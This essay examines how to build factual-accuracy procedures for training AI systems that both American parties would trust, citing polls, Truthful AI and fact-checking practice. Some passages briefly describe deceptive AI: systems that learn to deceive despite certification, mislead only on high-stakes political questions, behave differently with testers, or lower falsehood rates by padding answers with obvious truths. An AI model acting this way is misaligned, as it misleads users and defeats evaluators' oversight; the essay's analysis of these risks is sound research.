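# Designing factual-accuracy procedures that people across political divides would trust

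## What a factual-accuracy procedure is, and how far existing institutions are trusted

A factual-accuracy procedure is a written method for judging how accurate a statement is in its context. Its instructions must be precise enough that different people, or an AI system, would reach the same result by following them. Fact-checking organisations and encyclopaedias already work to written rules, but those rules leave much to the checker's discretion. Much of the interest in stricter methods comes from AI research. Developers who want a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to write and answer questions) to produce fewer falsehoods need a way to decide which of its statements are false. On political subjects, they need a method that people on opposite sides would accept.

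It is unclear how much such a procedure could reduce political division, since even a perfect one would help only with disagreements about facts. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked American adults what mainly divides the country. Of those polled, 43% chose reliance on different facts, and 54% chose different beliefs about how to deal with the country's problems.

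A factual-accuracy procedure would take in a sentence, its context and relevant evidence, and produce a score, the reasons for it and a level of confidence. One example sentence, from *Truthful AI* (2021), by Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, a group based mostly at Oxford, is "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment". The context might be that a chatbot wrote it in reply to a voter whose state is about to decide on a particular increase. The evidence could include employment studies and surveys of economists. In this hypothetical case, the score might be 4 out of 10, because competent studies have conflicting results and the sentence specifies no wage level and includes no qualification. The confidence might be low, because one more good study could change the score.

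Evans and colleagues suggest a way to handle such questions without settling the economics. Evaluators would fault the flat assertion as overconfident, but they would pass a version that reports what the evidence seems to show and adds that many people read it differently. A flat assertion of the opposite would also fail, so neither party gains from the rule. The voter would learn less than she wanted, but she could still ask the chatbot what surveys of economists have found, and that answer can be checked. Evans and colleagues also see a risk that AI systems would add too many caveats to every statement. They expect irritated users to push developers to reduce the caveats, and they concede that a skilled deceiver could mislead some people with hedged statements alone.

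### Truthful, honest and negligent

Two words that ordinary speech runs together need separating here. An AI system is truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. Evans and colleagues write the strict versions as conditionals over every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.

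In practice they call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods, and honest if it never asserts what it does not believe. A system that says nothing meets both conditions, so a developer has to reward useful answers as well as penalise false ones.

They prefer truthfulness to honesty as the standard because an evaluator can test it by checking a system's statements against the world. Testing honesty requires finding out what the system believes, and it is unclear whether present systems have beliefs in any useful sense. An honesty standard also leaves a loophole, since a system rewarded for a false statement and punished for insincerity could satisfy both pressures by coming to believe the falsehood.

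Nobody knows the whole truth about the world, including evaluators, and it would be unfair to penalise a system for an error that no system of its time could have caught. The notion of a negligent falsehood accounts for this. It is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Even a statement with a 60% chance of being true can be unacceptably likely to be false if the system presented it as certain. Whether the failure was negligent depends on the information the system had, what AI of the day could understand about the subject, and the standards of evidence in the field. The system's reason for making the statement doesn't matter. If it relied on a source that it had good grounds to believe, and the source was wrong, it was not negligent.

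Judging a statement therefore takes two steps. The first is to decide whether the statement is too likely to be false, using what Evans and colleagues call the ground truth process. This could be a panel of experts, a crowd, a prediction market or a set of AI systems. The second is to decide whether the system should have known, by comparing it with contemporary systems. Almost all the political difficulty is in the first step. *Truthful AI* outlines how the ground truth process might work but leaves its detailed design open.

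### The research problem

For someone training a language model, the task is to write a procedure for scoring the factual accuracy of text in a given setting, such as search-engine snippets, chatbot replies or the abstracts of scientific papers. The setting contains many contexts, such as each question a user types, and many different texts could appear in each context. The procedure takes a context and one of these texts and returns a number for factual accuracy. People must be able to carry it out with as few judgement calls as possible.

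Developers want unambiguous instructions because of how they train these models. In the most direct method, people score the model's answers, and developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the model towards answers that score well. If two scorers follow the same instructions but give the same answer a 3 and an 8, the model is trained on contradictory scores, a problem engineers call label noise. The developer also can no longer supervise the scorers, since a careless one looks just like a careful one who read the instructions differently. No amount of redrafting will remove every judgement call, and on political statements conscientious people from different parties will sometimes make those calls differently.

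The natural way to compare two such procedures is to ask which does more good when its scores are used to choose texts wherever accuracy matters. The answer depends partly on how strongly a model is trained to score well, because any score only approximates accuracy, and a model trained hard enough will produce texts that score well without being accurate. It also depends on readers, who will rely more on text that passes a procedure they understand and endorse. This reliance is one of the outcomes to count, so a procedure that half the country dismisses does badly even if its verdicts are correct. Wikipedia's experience with clear rules, and the number of designs that nobody has tried, give some reason to think that a better result is possible.

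### Trust and trustworthiness

People's trust in a procedure can change independently of its trustworthiness, which is how often it is in fact right and unbiased. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with at least a moderate amount of trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49%, while the Democratic share fell from 72% to 41%, according to AP-NORC (2026). Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president during that period. A change in the agencies' accuracy could hardly explain both shifts, so supporters of at least one party were probably responding to something else, and the change of president is the obvious candidate. It does not explain everything, because in 2020, also under Trump, 56% of Democrats had at least moderate trust in the agencies, compared with 48% of Republicans.

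The aim is a trustworthy procedure that also has broad trust, meaning that most people in each of the opposing groups trust it. Designers need to pursue both, because they could win trust just by flattering people, or build an excellent procedure that one party ignores. Researchers can look for broad trust in three kinds of evidence.

Stated trust is the cheapest kind to measure, because it only requires asking people in each group whether they trust the institution. The answers depend heavily on the question. In September 2026, Gallup found that 22% of Republicans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media (Fischer, *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*, 2026). In the same month, Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents had a lot of or some trust in information from national news organisations (*Americans’ Trust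 in Information From News Organizations Has Risen*, 2026). Anyone who wants to show that a new procedure is trusted more than the news media has to ask the same question about both.

A harder test is whether people accept verdicts that go against what their own side believes or wants. An experimenter can show people such a verdict and record whether they change their minds, or at least still call the procedure fair. Asking people about their principles is not a substitute. Only 21% of adults in the AP-NORC poll said that agreeing with information was very or extremely important to whether they considered it factual. Yet 66% of Republicans said that the Democratic Party's campaign messages are rarely or never factual, while 32% said so of their own party's. Among Democrats, 73% said this of Republican messages and 22% of Democratic ones. One party may be less accurate than the other, but the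 two groups cannot both be right about which. The test is most informative when independent evidence shows that the verdict is correct, because accepting wrong verdicts would only show that people are gullible.

How often people use a source is also only loosely linked to how much they trust it. In the same poll, 42% of adults got information about the government from social media at least once a day, and 12% had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in it. For public television and radio, the figures were 19% and 27%. People evidently use what is convenient. A more telling measure for a factual-accuracy procedure would be whether people keep using it after it has ruled against their side a few times.

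### The baseline to beat

Polls on existing institutions measure almost only stated trust. The American ones show the divide most clearly because there are two large parties to compare. Besides the figures on news, Pew Research Center has two series on professions. *Majority of Americans express low confidence in journalists* (2026) uses a survey from December 2025, and *Americans’ confidence in scientists* (2026) uses one from 20 to 26 October 2025, according to the dates in SSRS's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*. The party figures for fact-checkers are much older and come from a 2019 Pew survey, which Political Wire's *Most Republicans Say Fact Checkers Are Biased* (2019) summarises.

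| Institution, and the answer counted | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass media: great deal or fair amount of trust | Sept 2026 | 50% | 22% | Fischer |
| National news organisations: a lot of or some trust | Sept 2026 | 73% | 50% | Pew Research Center |
| Local news organisations: a lot of or some trust | Sept 2026 | 81% | 69% | Pew Research Center |
| Social media sites: a lot of or some trust | Sept 2026 | 40% | 37% | Pew Research Center |
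| Federal agencies: at least moderate trust | July–Aug 2026 | 41% | 49% | AP-NORC |
| Journalists: great deal or fair amount of confidence | Dec 2025 | 61% | 25% | Pew Research Center |
| Scientists: great deal or fair amount of confidence | Oct 2025 | 90% | 65% | Pew Research Center |
| Fact-checkers: deal fairly with all sides | 2019 | 69% | 28% | Political Wire |

Only scientists and local news organisations are trusted by a clear majority in both parties. A small gap between the parties can reflect shared distrust, as the row for social media shows. Federal advice on vaccination is also distrusted across parties. The Iron Mountain Daily News (2026) reported from the AP-NORC poll that about six in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents alike have little or no trust in it.

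The result for scientists offers limited reassurance. Pew asked whether scientists act in the public's best interests, and a person can believe they do while doubting their findings. The Republican figure also fell by 22 percentage points between April 2020 and December 2021, early in the pandemic, when the parties came to dispute scientific claims about masks and vaccines. It has stayed roughly level since. A procedure for checking political claims would face such party disputes from the start.

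Trust in the news media has recently recovered a little. Gallup measured it at between 68% and 72% in the 1970s, at a record low of 28% in September 2025, and at 33% a year later. *U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026) attributes the rise mainly to Republicans, whose trust went from 8% to 22%. But YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026), which asks about named outlets, found a fall in Republicans' trust. Its score for each outlet is the share of people who call it trustworthy minus the share who call it untrustworthy, and the Republican average fell over the year from −1 to −6. Republicans may have come to trust "the media" in general more but particular outlets less, or the difference may come from the polls' timing and methods.

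Republican trust in national news organisations also fluctuated in Pew's surveys, from 40% in September 2024 to 53% the following March and 44% six months after that. If trust in a new procedure rose five or ten points in its first year, that alone would prove very little. Researchers would need to compare the rise with changes in trust in comparable institutions over the same months.

Pew Research Center's *Majorities in Both Parties Say Media Criticism Keeps Politicians in Check* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 89% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans said criticism from news organisations keeps political leaders from doing things they shouldn't. Most Republicans seem to want somebody to do this job, though many distrust the people who do it now. Support for the principle has often depended on which party holds the presidency, but the Republican figure has risen since 2024 even though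 a Republican is back in office.

Fact-checkers are the existing institution most similar to a factual-accuracy procedure. In 2019, 70% of Republicans said that fact-checkers tend to favour one side, compared with 29% of Democrats, the widest party gap in the table. Independents split almost evenly. The profession's position has since weakened. Meta has ended its fact-checking programme, and the number of fact-checking sites worldwide has begun to fall, as Axios reported in *America's fact fight fades*. It is unclear whether Republican opinion has changed since 2019.

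AI chatbots are trusted even less. In the AP-NORC poll, 7% of adults had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in information about the government from a chatbot, 22% had a moderate amount, and 71% had little or none, the worst result among the fifteen sources listed. Republicans and Democrats, including leaners, make up the great bulk of the population, so if only 29% of all adults have at least moderate trust, there can't be a majority who do in both parties. Use is also low. Pew Research Center's *Weekly Roundup* puts the share of adults using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections at 8%.

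In the AP-NORC poll, only 9% of adults said they would be very or extremely likely to consider information factual because an AI bot had verified it, compared with 49% for verification by scientists and 60% for information based in data. This is a problem for any plan to have an AI system apply the procedure. However, 71% said that an explanation of how the information was gathered matters a great deal to them. People might therefore trust an AI system more if it showed its data and reasoning than if it only gave a verdict, though what people say would persuade them is weak evidence of what does.

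Both parties trust a few individual news sources. Bauder's *Study finds little agreement between Republicans and Democrats on media sources* reports that, of about 30 sources in a 2025 Pew survey, only Forbes and The Wall Street Journal were more trusted than distrusted in each party. KPBS's *Trust in the news remains divided* (2025) picks out Forbes, The Economist and The Weather Channel from YouGov's poll of 52 sources that year as trusted by both parties. One possible explanation is that people soon find out whether a weather or business report was right, and may be worse off if it was wrong. Another is that the parties disagree comparatively little about these subjects. The polls do not separate these explanations, which have different implications for a factual-accuracy procedure. If people trust The Weather Channel because they can check its forecasts, a procedure could earn the same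 trust by building a public record on claims that events later settle. If they trust it because weather is not a partisan subject, that record would do little to earn trust on contested subjects such as the minimum wage.

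## Reasons to expect that a procedure could be trusted more widely, and the objections

The argument that a factual-accuracy procedure could win broad trust starts from Wikipedia's experience and from the many designs that nobody has tried. A pessimist could object that polls show the parties disagreeing about journalists, fact-checkers and federal agencies, so they would presumably disagree about any new institution that ruled on the same subjects.

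### The argument from Wikipedia and untried designs

With its unstated steps filled in, the argument goes like this:

1. Wikipedia shows that clear rules can make people trust a source much more than they otherwise would.
2. Wikipedia can only use rules that scattered volunteers are willing to follow, and that still work when vandals try to exploit them. A procedure with paid staff or AI assistance could use slower and duller methods, and would not have to let everybody take part.
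3. The range of possible procedures is therefore much wider than the range that anyone has tried, and some of the untried ones would appeal more to people of opposing politics.
4. Enough people will accept an uncongenial verdict if they think the process behind it was fair.
5. Therefore, researchers could probably design a procedure with much broader trust than current institutions have.

The fourth premise is easy to leave out, but the argument fails without it, because a wider choice of processes doesn't help if people reject any process that rules against their side. The conclusion is fairly modest, since it allows that some people will never trust the procedure. Even a small gain in trust over today's fact-checkers could be worth the effort.

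Wikipedia's main rule on accuracy, verifiability, requires that a reliable published source support what an article states. Two editors who disagree about how a tax cut affected the economy therefore only have to settle what the sources report, which is a narrower dispute that outsiders can follow. This plausibly makes readers trust the result more, but there is no version of Wikipedia without the rule to compare it with. Readers may also trust Wikipedia because most of its articles have nothing to do with politics.

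The evidence on political subjects is less encouraging. *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Bayer, 2024) reviews a report from a conservative think-tank that measured the sentiment and emotion around political terms in English Wikipedia articles. The report found a mild to moderate left-leaning bias, with right-leaning terms appearing more often alongside negative sentiment, anger and disgust. Tone is a poor measure of accuracy, since an accurate article about a scandal will contain unpleasant words. Still, the verifiability rule does little to prevent this kind of slant, because editors could find a good source for every sentence and still choose harsher sentences for one side.

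The second premise is right that a paid staff could do things that volunteers won't, such as reading every study on a question in full. But Wikipedia's openness may be part of why people trust it. A reader who dislikes a sentence can look up who wrote it and try to change it. A closed staff would need some other way to let critics take part. Replacing the volunteers wouldn't end manipulation either, because people would have a strong incentive to try to control a procedure that shaped what AI systems tell millions of people.

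One untried design is to hide political markers from the people who judge a claim. They might see "the governor's tax cut raised employment" without learning which governor it was. This would work less well when a claim's subject reveals its political side, as it often does with abortion or gun control.

Another design would express disputed standards of evidence as numbers, such as the weight a randomised trial receives compared with an observational study or a survey of economists. Two people who disagree about the minimum wage could each enter their own weights and see whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, they would know their disagreement has some other cause.

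Evans and colleagues drafted a protocol, left out of *Truthful AI*, that raises the falsity of each statement to the fourth power, so that one definite falsehood counts for much more than several doubtful statements. Suppose that falsity is the probability that a statement is false, and that the penalties are added together. A statement that is certainly false gets a penalty of 1. Four statements that are each 75% likely to be true get a total penalty of 4 × 0.25⁴, or about 0.016, whereas without the fourth power their total would also be 1. The choice of four was a best guess based on a few examples. A critic who thinks it too lenient towards doubtful statements can see the number and argue for a lower one, which is harder to do when a fact-checker weighs errors by unwritten judgment.

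A procedure could also settle some questions by debate, with two advocates arguing opposite sides before a judge. However, one commenter in the online discussion of *Truthful AI* pointed out that Ought, a research organisation that experimented with debate, had found it very difficult to design rules that bring out the truth when the debaters don't care about it, and political advocates often have priorities other than the truth.

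Even if a procedure were broadly trusted, developers would still have to train an AI system that follows it, and the public would have to believe that the system does. In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Hilton (2022) proposes building language models that rarely state negligent falsehoods, but notes that it is unclear how such a model should answer controversial questions. The criteria in *Truthful AI* were too imprecise to train a model on. Optimists hold the reasonable but unproven view that enough effort would overcome these obstacles.

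Many different procedures may also be good enough to avoid the worst outcomes. If so, the details matter little and the research effort would do more good elsewhere. But most statements are not politically sensitive, and a better procedure would make AI systems more accurate about subjects like medicine or car repair even if the parties never agreed about politically sensitive ones.

### What AI could add

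Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *Truthful AI*, gives further reasons for optimism in *Project ideas* (2024), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. One reason is that AI could make investigation much cheaper. Society can sometimes agree when the evidence is overwhelming, and he expects that cheap, competent research could produce such evidence on much harder questions. A fact-checker with one afternoon might read three studies of the minimum wage, while an AI system could read every study, rerun the analyses and look for why their results conflict.

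This would help most where the evidence exists but nobody has had time to go through it, and less where the evidence is missing, such as when no state has ever run the relevant comparison.

Finnveden also points out that researchers can control what an AI system has seen, which they can't do with a human expert. They could train a system only on text written before a certain date, ask it about later events, and count how often it is right. They could then change its method of investigation and repeat the test. If it kept giving correct answers to questions it had never seen answered, that would be evidence that its research methods work and that it reports what it finds without much bias. He hopes researchers could also learn which habits of reasoning best predict the right answer, and then use those habits on questions whose answers aren't known.

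The last step is doubtful. A commenter on the work of Evans and colleagues observed that prediction markets and open-source software, two decentralised systems with good reputations, deal with subjects where feedback from reality is clear and fairly quick. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but no similar feedback will settle what causes differences in outcomes between social groups. A system could forecast inflation very well and still be biased about race or gender, where no later event would expose the bias. Researchers could partly address this by testing the system on questions that are both partisan and checkable, such as whether crime will rise in a city after a disputed change in policing. If an AI system did equally well when the answer pleased Republicans and when it pleased Democrats, that would be more relevant evidence than its record on inflation.

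Most people would not read the test results. Finnveden expects that people without the time or technical knowledge to check a system will rely on its track record, or on endorsements from people and institutions they already trust. For some readers, it may be enough that others can check the work. His example is GiveWell, which evaluates charities and writes up its research in enough detail for critics to spot-check it.

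For a divided public, the endorsements would have to come from both sides. A later essay, Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), suggests that institutions with different political affiliations could each verify the claims made for a central AI project, or could each train their own truth-seeking system and see whether the answers converge. If a conservative institute and a progressive one separately reached the same verdict, supporters of each could accept it by trusting their own side's institute. The agreement would mean less if both systems had been trained on much the same text, because they could then make the same mistakes.

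### Do people accept unwelcome results from a fair process?

Psychologists have studied this question since the 1970s under the name of procedural justice, often in courts and workplaces. The best-known work is Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), which drew on interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and the courts, 804 of whom were interviewed again a year later. Those who thought officials had used fair procedures were more likely to regard the police and courts as legitimate, and this mattered more than whether they had got the result they wanted. If the same holds for factual verdicts, designers should concentrate on what people associate with fair treatment, such as a chance to put their case and a neutral decision-maker.

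But Tyler's interviews measured how fair people thought a process was. A designer can't control that directly and can only change the process and hope that people notice. People who have just lost may also call the process unfair because they lost, in which case part of the effect attributed to fairness comes from the outcome.

In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019) ran many experiments, some using written scenarios and others in real settings, to compare how much people's acceptance of a decision depended on how it was reached and on whether they liked it. They reproduced earlier findings that procedure affects acceptance, but found that a favourable outcome was by far the strongest influence. They conclude that democratic governments can do little to win acceptance for their policies through the procedures available to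 them.

That seriously weakens the idea that good rules will reconcile people to losing. It does less to weaken the argument for a new procedure, because any accurate institution will sometimes give unwelcome verdicts and lose some trust as a result. That argument depends on whether people would accept the same verdict more readily from the new procedure than from a fact-checker. Suppose that 45% of Republicans accept an unwelcome verdict from a fact-checker, that 85% accept a welcome one, and that better rules add ten points to the first figure. A majority of Republicans, 55%, would then accept the unwelcome verdict, even though the effect of the outcome, at 40 points, is four times that of the rules.

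The experiments are more worrying when the competitor is a partisan source that never gives its audience an unwelcome verdict. Making a procedure fairer is unlikely to make up for that advantage. A trustworthy procedure would have to rely on some readers wanting to know when their side is wrong, or on occasions when being wrong would hurt them.

It is also uncertain how far findings about decisions apply to factual verdicts. A person can accept a decision by complying with it while still thinking it was a mistake. Accepting a factual verdict means changing her mind, or at least becoming less sure, which may be harder. But a verdict that crime fell last year doesn't cost her any money or close her child's school, so she may have less reason to resist it. Researchers could test this by giving people the same unwelcome verdict from procedures with different rules.

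### Judging a procedure by its verdicts

The Chicago interviews and the later experiments do not establish why people think less of a process that rules against them. Wishful thinking is one explanation, but a careful reader would sometimes also lower her opinion of the process. Suppose she is 90% sure that a claim is false. She thinks the procedure is equally likely to be reliable, and so right nine times in ten, or biased, and so certain to call this claim true whatever the evidence. If the procedure then calls the claim true, she has reason to think it is more likely biased than reliable.

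By her estimate, a reliable procedure had an 18% chance of giving that verdict (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), and a biased one was certain to give it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, then lowers her confidence that the procedure is reliable from 50% to about 15% (0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 1) ≈ 0.15). Her estimate that the claim is true rises only from 10% to 16%. A second reader who had the same suspicion of bias, but was 90% sure that the claim was true, would still think the procedure 45% likely to be reliable. The two readers began with equal trust in the procedure and reasoned correctly, but after one verdict their trust differs by 30 percentage points.

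Partisans may also notice a pattern across verdicts. A commenter on the work of Evans and colleagues compared two ratings by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. Donald Trump had said that there were "no guns whatsoever" at the Capitol riot, and PolitiFact rated this false. Joe Biden had said that people vaccinated against the coronavirus "cannot spread it to you", and PolitiFact rated this half true. Taken literally, both statements were false because there were exceptions to each. The commenter saw no credible case for reading Trump strictly and Biden loosely.

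One participant replied that a smaller difference in the ratings was justified because "whatsoever" stresses the literal meaning, and called for more precise rules about ambiguous statements. They offered "can never spread it to you" as an equally bad version of Biden's claim. Another participant objected that "cannot" and "can never" mean practically the same thing, which suggests that people who want a precise rule can still disagree about what it should be.

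Another reply was that any institution will get some cases wrong, so critics should ask how often it is right across all its statements, including the easy ones, and how it compares with the alternatives. That is the correct standard for trustworthiness, but most people will never see the full record. They will see the two or three verdicts that their own side is angry about, so a designer has to expect trust to depend on a small, unrepresentative sample.

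One remedy is to build a track record before ruling on claims that make people angry. If the first reader had started out 95% sure that the procedure was reliable, the same verdict would have lowered her trust only to 77% and raised her estimate that the claim was true from 10% to 41%. She would still think the claim more likely false than true, but she would have good reason to look at the evidence again. Finnveden similarly argues for starting early, because reputations take a long time to build and the first good organisation in a field may have a lasting advantage over later ones.

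He also proposes asking people to agree on a method before they know its results. He calls this a veil of ignorance, after the idea in political philosophy that people choose fairer rules when they don't know how the rules will affect them. He notes in his later essay that someone who sincerely believes her views will expect a reliable method to support them, so she has reason to endorse it in advance. If she has publicly called the method reliable, she may be more inclined to consider its results when they contradict her views.

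His model is the Congressional Budget Office, which Congress set up in the 1970s as a non-partisan source of information to reduce its reliance on the president's budget office. He regards it as fairly successful. It may have been easier to set up because both parties could expect to face a president from the other side at some point, and would then want figures the president did not control. Voters have no such arrangement, and they could benefit from a neutral source of facts in the long run but still prefer a favourable one at every election.

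The veil works only once for each question. Finnveden acknowledges that once people know which side a method favours, those who stand to lose have a reason to deny that it is reliable. He also worries that some people will ask their AI assistants to shield them from views they find reprehensible, including correct ones. A fair procedure can't help with that, because these people would never see the verdicts that might change their minds.

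On some subjects, people already have some idea of whom a "truthful" system might favour. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models (programs that score another model's answers during its training) on several popular datasets of true and false statements. The resulting models tended to lean left. A Republican could conclude that the datasets are biased, and a Democrat could conclude that the facts favour her side. Either way, a Republican asked to endorse such a system in advance has grounds to hesitate.

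The method could still work for questions that have not yet come up. Party representatives could agree on the rules and on which kinds of evidence will count before a new policy takes effect, when no one has results to defend. The agreement would not bind voters, but a politician who later rejected the verdict would have to explain why she had accepted the rules.

### When people trust a procedure that is wrong

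It would be bad for most people in both parties to trust the procedure if it were wrong often enough. In the discussion under *Truthful AI*, a commenter described how the proposals of Evans and colleagues might do such harm. Without the proposals, developers would mostly train AI systems to hold people's attention, the systems would produce a lot of nonsense, and people would learn to distrust them. With the proposals, well-meaning policymakers might create prestigious "Ministries of Truth" that certify systems as truthful when they follow the party line. The systems would still learn to deceive, or would come to believe the party line, but the certificates would persuade more people to trust them.

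Wider trust makes a good procedure more beneficial and a bad one more harmful. Suppose that a share r of readers act on the verdicts and that the procedure is right with probability p. If a correct verdict gives each of these readers a benefit b and a wrong one does them harm h, the average benefit per reader is r × (p × b − (1 − p) × h). More trust raises r, but the procedure does more good than harm only if p is greater than h ÷ (b + h). If an error does four times as much harm as a correct verdict does good, the procedure must be right more than 80% of the time.

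The commenter's comparison depends on people learning to distrust AI systems if nobody intervenes, and there are reasons to doubt that they would. Companies have a commercial motive to make their systems accurate on uncontroversial subjects, because a system that is obviously wrong all the time is not much use. On controversial subjects, they have a motive to stay close to what the audience already believes. Fluent and witty writing also wins people over, and human charlatans keep devoted followers despite saying many false things. Governments or companies will probably set some standards for AI falsehoods anyway, and those standards may be better if careful work on the subject already exists.

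Five years later, the commenter's prediction looks partly right, because few Americans trust what chatbots tell them about the government. Their distrust is a crude form of protection, since people who distrust everything a chatbot tells them also miss what it gets right. It also protects only those who act on it, and people often use sources they say they distrust.

Another commenter argued that, on questions without quick feedback, nobody knows much about how to protect the bodies that judge truth from political capture. Evans, in *All of Owain_Evans's Comments + Replies*, answered that capture is a matter of degree. Researchers can ask what percentage of a body's answers are false or inaccurate because of bias, and he expected some bodies to do much better than others. He also expected that many questions people ask AI would have little to do with politics, such as whether a doctor has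 experience in a particular specialty, and that only an extremely biased body would get those wrong.

The reply to Evans was that the average might hide the danger. A system trained by a politically biased method might be trying to advance a political agenda rather than tell the truth. It could then answer nearly everything correctly and mislead people only on a few especially important questions. In the calculation above, p would be high, but the errors would fall where h is largest. A procedure that is right 99% of the time could still do great damage if the remaining 1% concerned who had won an election. Anyone publishing an accuracy rate should therefore report the results for high-stakes political claims separately.

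Trusted procedures can also go wrong even when no group has captured them. As one commenter put it, a sixteenth-century society that used these methods would have built an AI that recommended leeches for a fever. Its experts would have been sincere and its public satisfied. Evans and colleagues warn that a fixed way of deciding what is true could entrench the errors of its time. They recommend that AI systems remain free to propose unconventional theories, and that evaluators not be strongly bound by earlier rulings. Both measures would make mistakes easier to correct, but the second could reduce trust, because partisans may see a reversed ruling as evidence that the evaluators yielded to pressure.

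As a different safeguard, Evans suggested that truthfulness standards could be voluntary, with several competing bodies evaluating AI systems, so that no single body could impose its errors on everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his forecasts about AI, replied that individual choice would be enough to divide the internet by ideology. Each major ideology would have its own AI systems and standards, and people who did not fully agree with any of them would have to put up with some propaganda. A poll might then find that most Republicans and most Democrats trust the evaluator they use, but this would not be broad trust, because the two groups would be relying on evaluators that contradict each other.

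## Choosing the claims and fixing what they mean

Before looking at any evidence, a fact-checker has to decide which statements to check and what each one means. Much of the suspicion of bias starts with these decisions, because a checker who gets every fact right can still favour one side by choosing its opponents' worst statements or reading them harshly. The procedure would need written rules for both decisions.

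### Which claims to check

At most American fact-checking organisations, editors choose the claims. According to *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023), PolitiFact's editors ask whether a statement contains a verifiable fact, seems misleading or sounds wrong, is significant, is likely to be repeated, and would make a typical person wonder if it is true. FactCheck.org looks for claims of national significance and usually drops those that appear to be true. Snopes mainly checks claims that interest its readers. The Washington Post's Fact Checker also takes readers' suggestions, but during Donald Trump's first term it tried to cover everything he said in public and catalogued 30,573 false or misleading statements, while PolitiFact rated 938 of his statements.

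Editors have to be selective because they have few staff. Duke Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* counted just over 1,300 claims that state and local fact-checkers examined between January 2022 and that year's election, while thousands more went unchecked. Most editors choose claims that look wrong, though some do so more than others. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, found that 29% of Snopes's articles ended in a verdict of true or mostly true, compared with 11% of PolitiFact's. Because these shares depend on which claims editors choose, they don't show that the people PolitiFact checks are less honest.

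People differ in which claims sound wrong to them. Suppose two parties each make 1,000 checkable claims in a campaign, and 100 of each party's claims are false. Editors pick 100 claims from each party to check. They notice Party A's errors more easily, so 60 of the claims they pick from Party A are false, compared with 30 from Party B. Every verdict they publish is correct, but a reader who counts the verdicts will think Party A is wrong twice as often as Party B.

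*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper on using AI against misinformation, describes a circular problem with this kind of selection. The designers of a system that flags misinformation can't be sure that the flagged items are misinformation unless they know the flagging is reliable, and they can't know that without first knowing that the items are misinformation. An editor who chooses claims she suspects are false is a little better off, because careful checking will show her which suspicions were unfounded, but it won't show her the false claims she never suspected.

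A procedure could instead check whatever its users ask about. Editors' preferences would then not decide which claims are checked, and the work would go to claims that somebody is unsure of. This would suit a chatbot, which mostly responds to questions. However, the people who send in requests are not typical of the public, and a party's supporters could organise to submit hundreds of the other side's claims. A tally of the results would partly reflect how actively each party's supporters submitted requests.

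The third option is to draw a random sample from a defined pool, such as every checkable sentence in the party leaders' speeches and debates. In the example above, 100 random claims from each party would include about ten false ones per party. Random sampling avoids the circularity because nobody has to judge which claims are suspicious.

The main drawback is the amount of work. Checkers would need nearly 700 claims from each party to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, at the usual 5% significance level, if one party is wrong 10% of the time and the other 15%. That is a lot for a human staff (PolitiFact rated 938 of Trump's statements in four years), and many of the sampled claims would be dull. AI assistance might make it feasible. Somebody also has to decide which sources to sample from, and including talk radio or campaign emails could change the result. Sampling claims in proportion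 to their audience would help, because a falsehood that ten million people hear matters more than one in a speech to a local club.

Speakers might also try to improve their scores without becoming more accurate. Evans and colleagues point out that when evaluators count falsehoods per claim, an AI system can lower its rate by adding obviously true claims. A politician could do the same. Evaluators can make this harder by using several measures, such as falsehoods per claim and falsehoods per conversation. They also need a sample that resembles real use, since a system might behave differently with testers than with the public. Evans and colleagues suggest searching a new system's first few hundred real conversations for falsehoods, with the users' consent.

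A sensible procedure would probably combine these methods. It could answer users' requests one at a time, but use only the random sample for any statement about which party or politician is more accurate. Fact-checkers' own regulators have been less strict about sampling. In the non-partisanship section of *Organization*, an assessment of The Washington Post's Fact Checker, the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) asked the applicant for ten fact checks representing the scope and consistency of its work. An organisation that picks its own ten can easily look balanced, so an assessor could draw them at random instead.

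### Weighing the possible readings of a statement

Evans and colleagues recommend deciding what a statement claims separately from deciding whether it is true. If one group does the interpreting, all the evaluators will judge the same claims, and critics can see which step they object to. Developers could also automate one of the steps before they know how to automate the other. The whole process would go like this:

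1. Split the statement into single claims, keeping the context that affects their meaning.
2. List the plausible readings of each claim.
3. Give each reading a weight according to how likely listeners are to take the claim that way. The weights add up to 1.
4. Score the accuracy of each reading from 0 to 1.
5. Multiply each score by its weight and add the results.

"Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world", an example from Evans and colleagues, is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest in volume. The final score for a claim with two readings is w₁a₁ + w₂a₂, where w is a reading's weight and a is its accuracy. The weights depend on listeners rather than the speaker's private intention, because the purpose is to protect listeners from deception.

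A political example is the claim "The governor cut school funding." Suppose funding rose slightly in dollars but prices rose faster, and a few districts got fewer dollars. If the claim means schools got fewer dollars, its accuracy might be 0.2. If it means the money bought less than before, its accuracy might be 0.9. If these readings have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the claim's score is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41, so it fails if the pass mark is 0.5.

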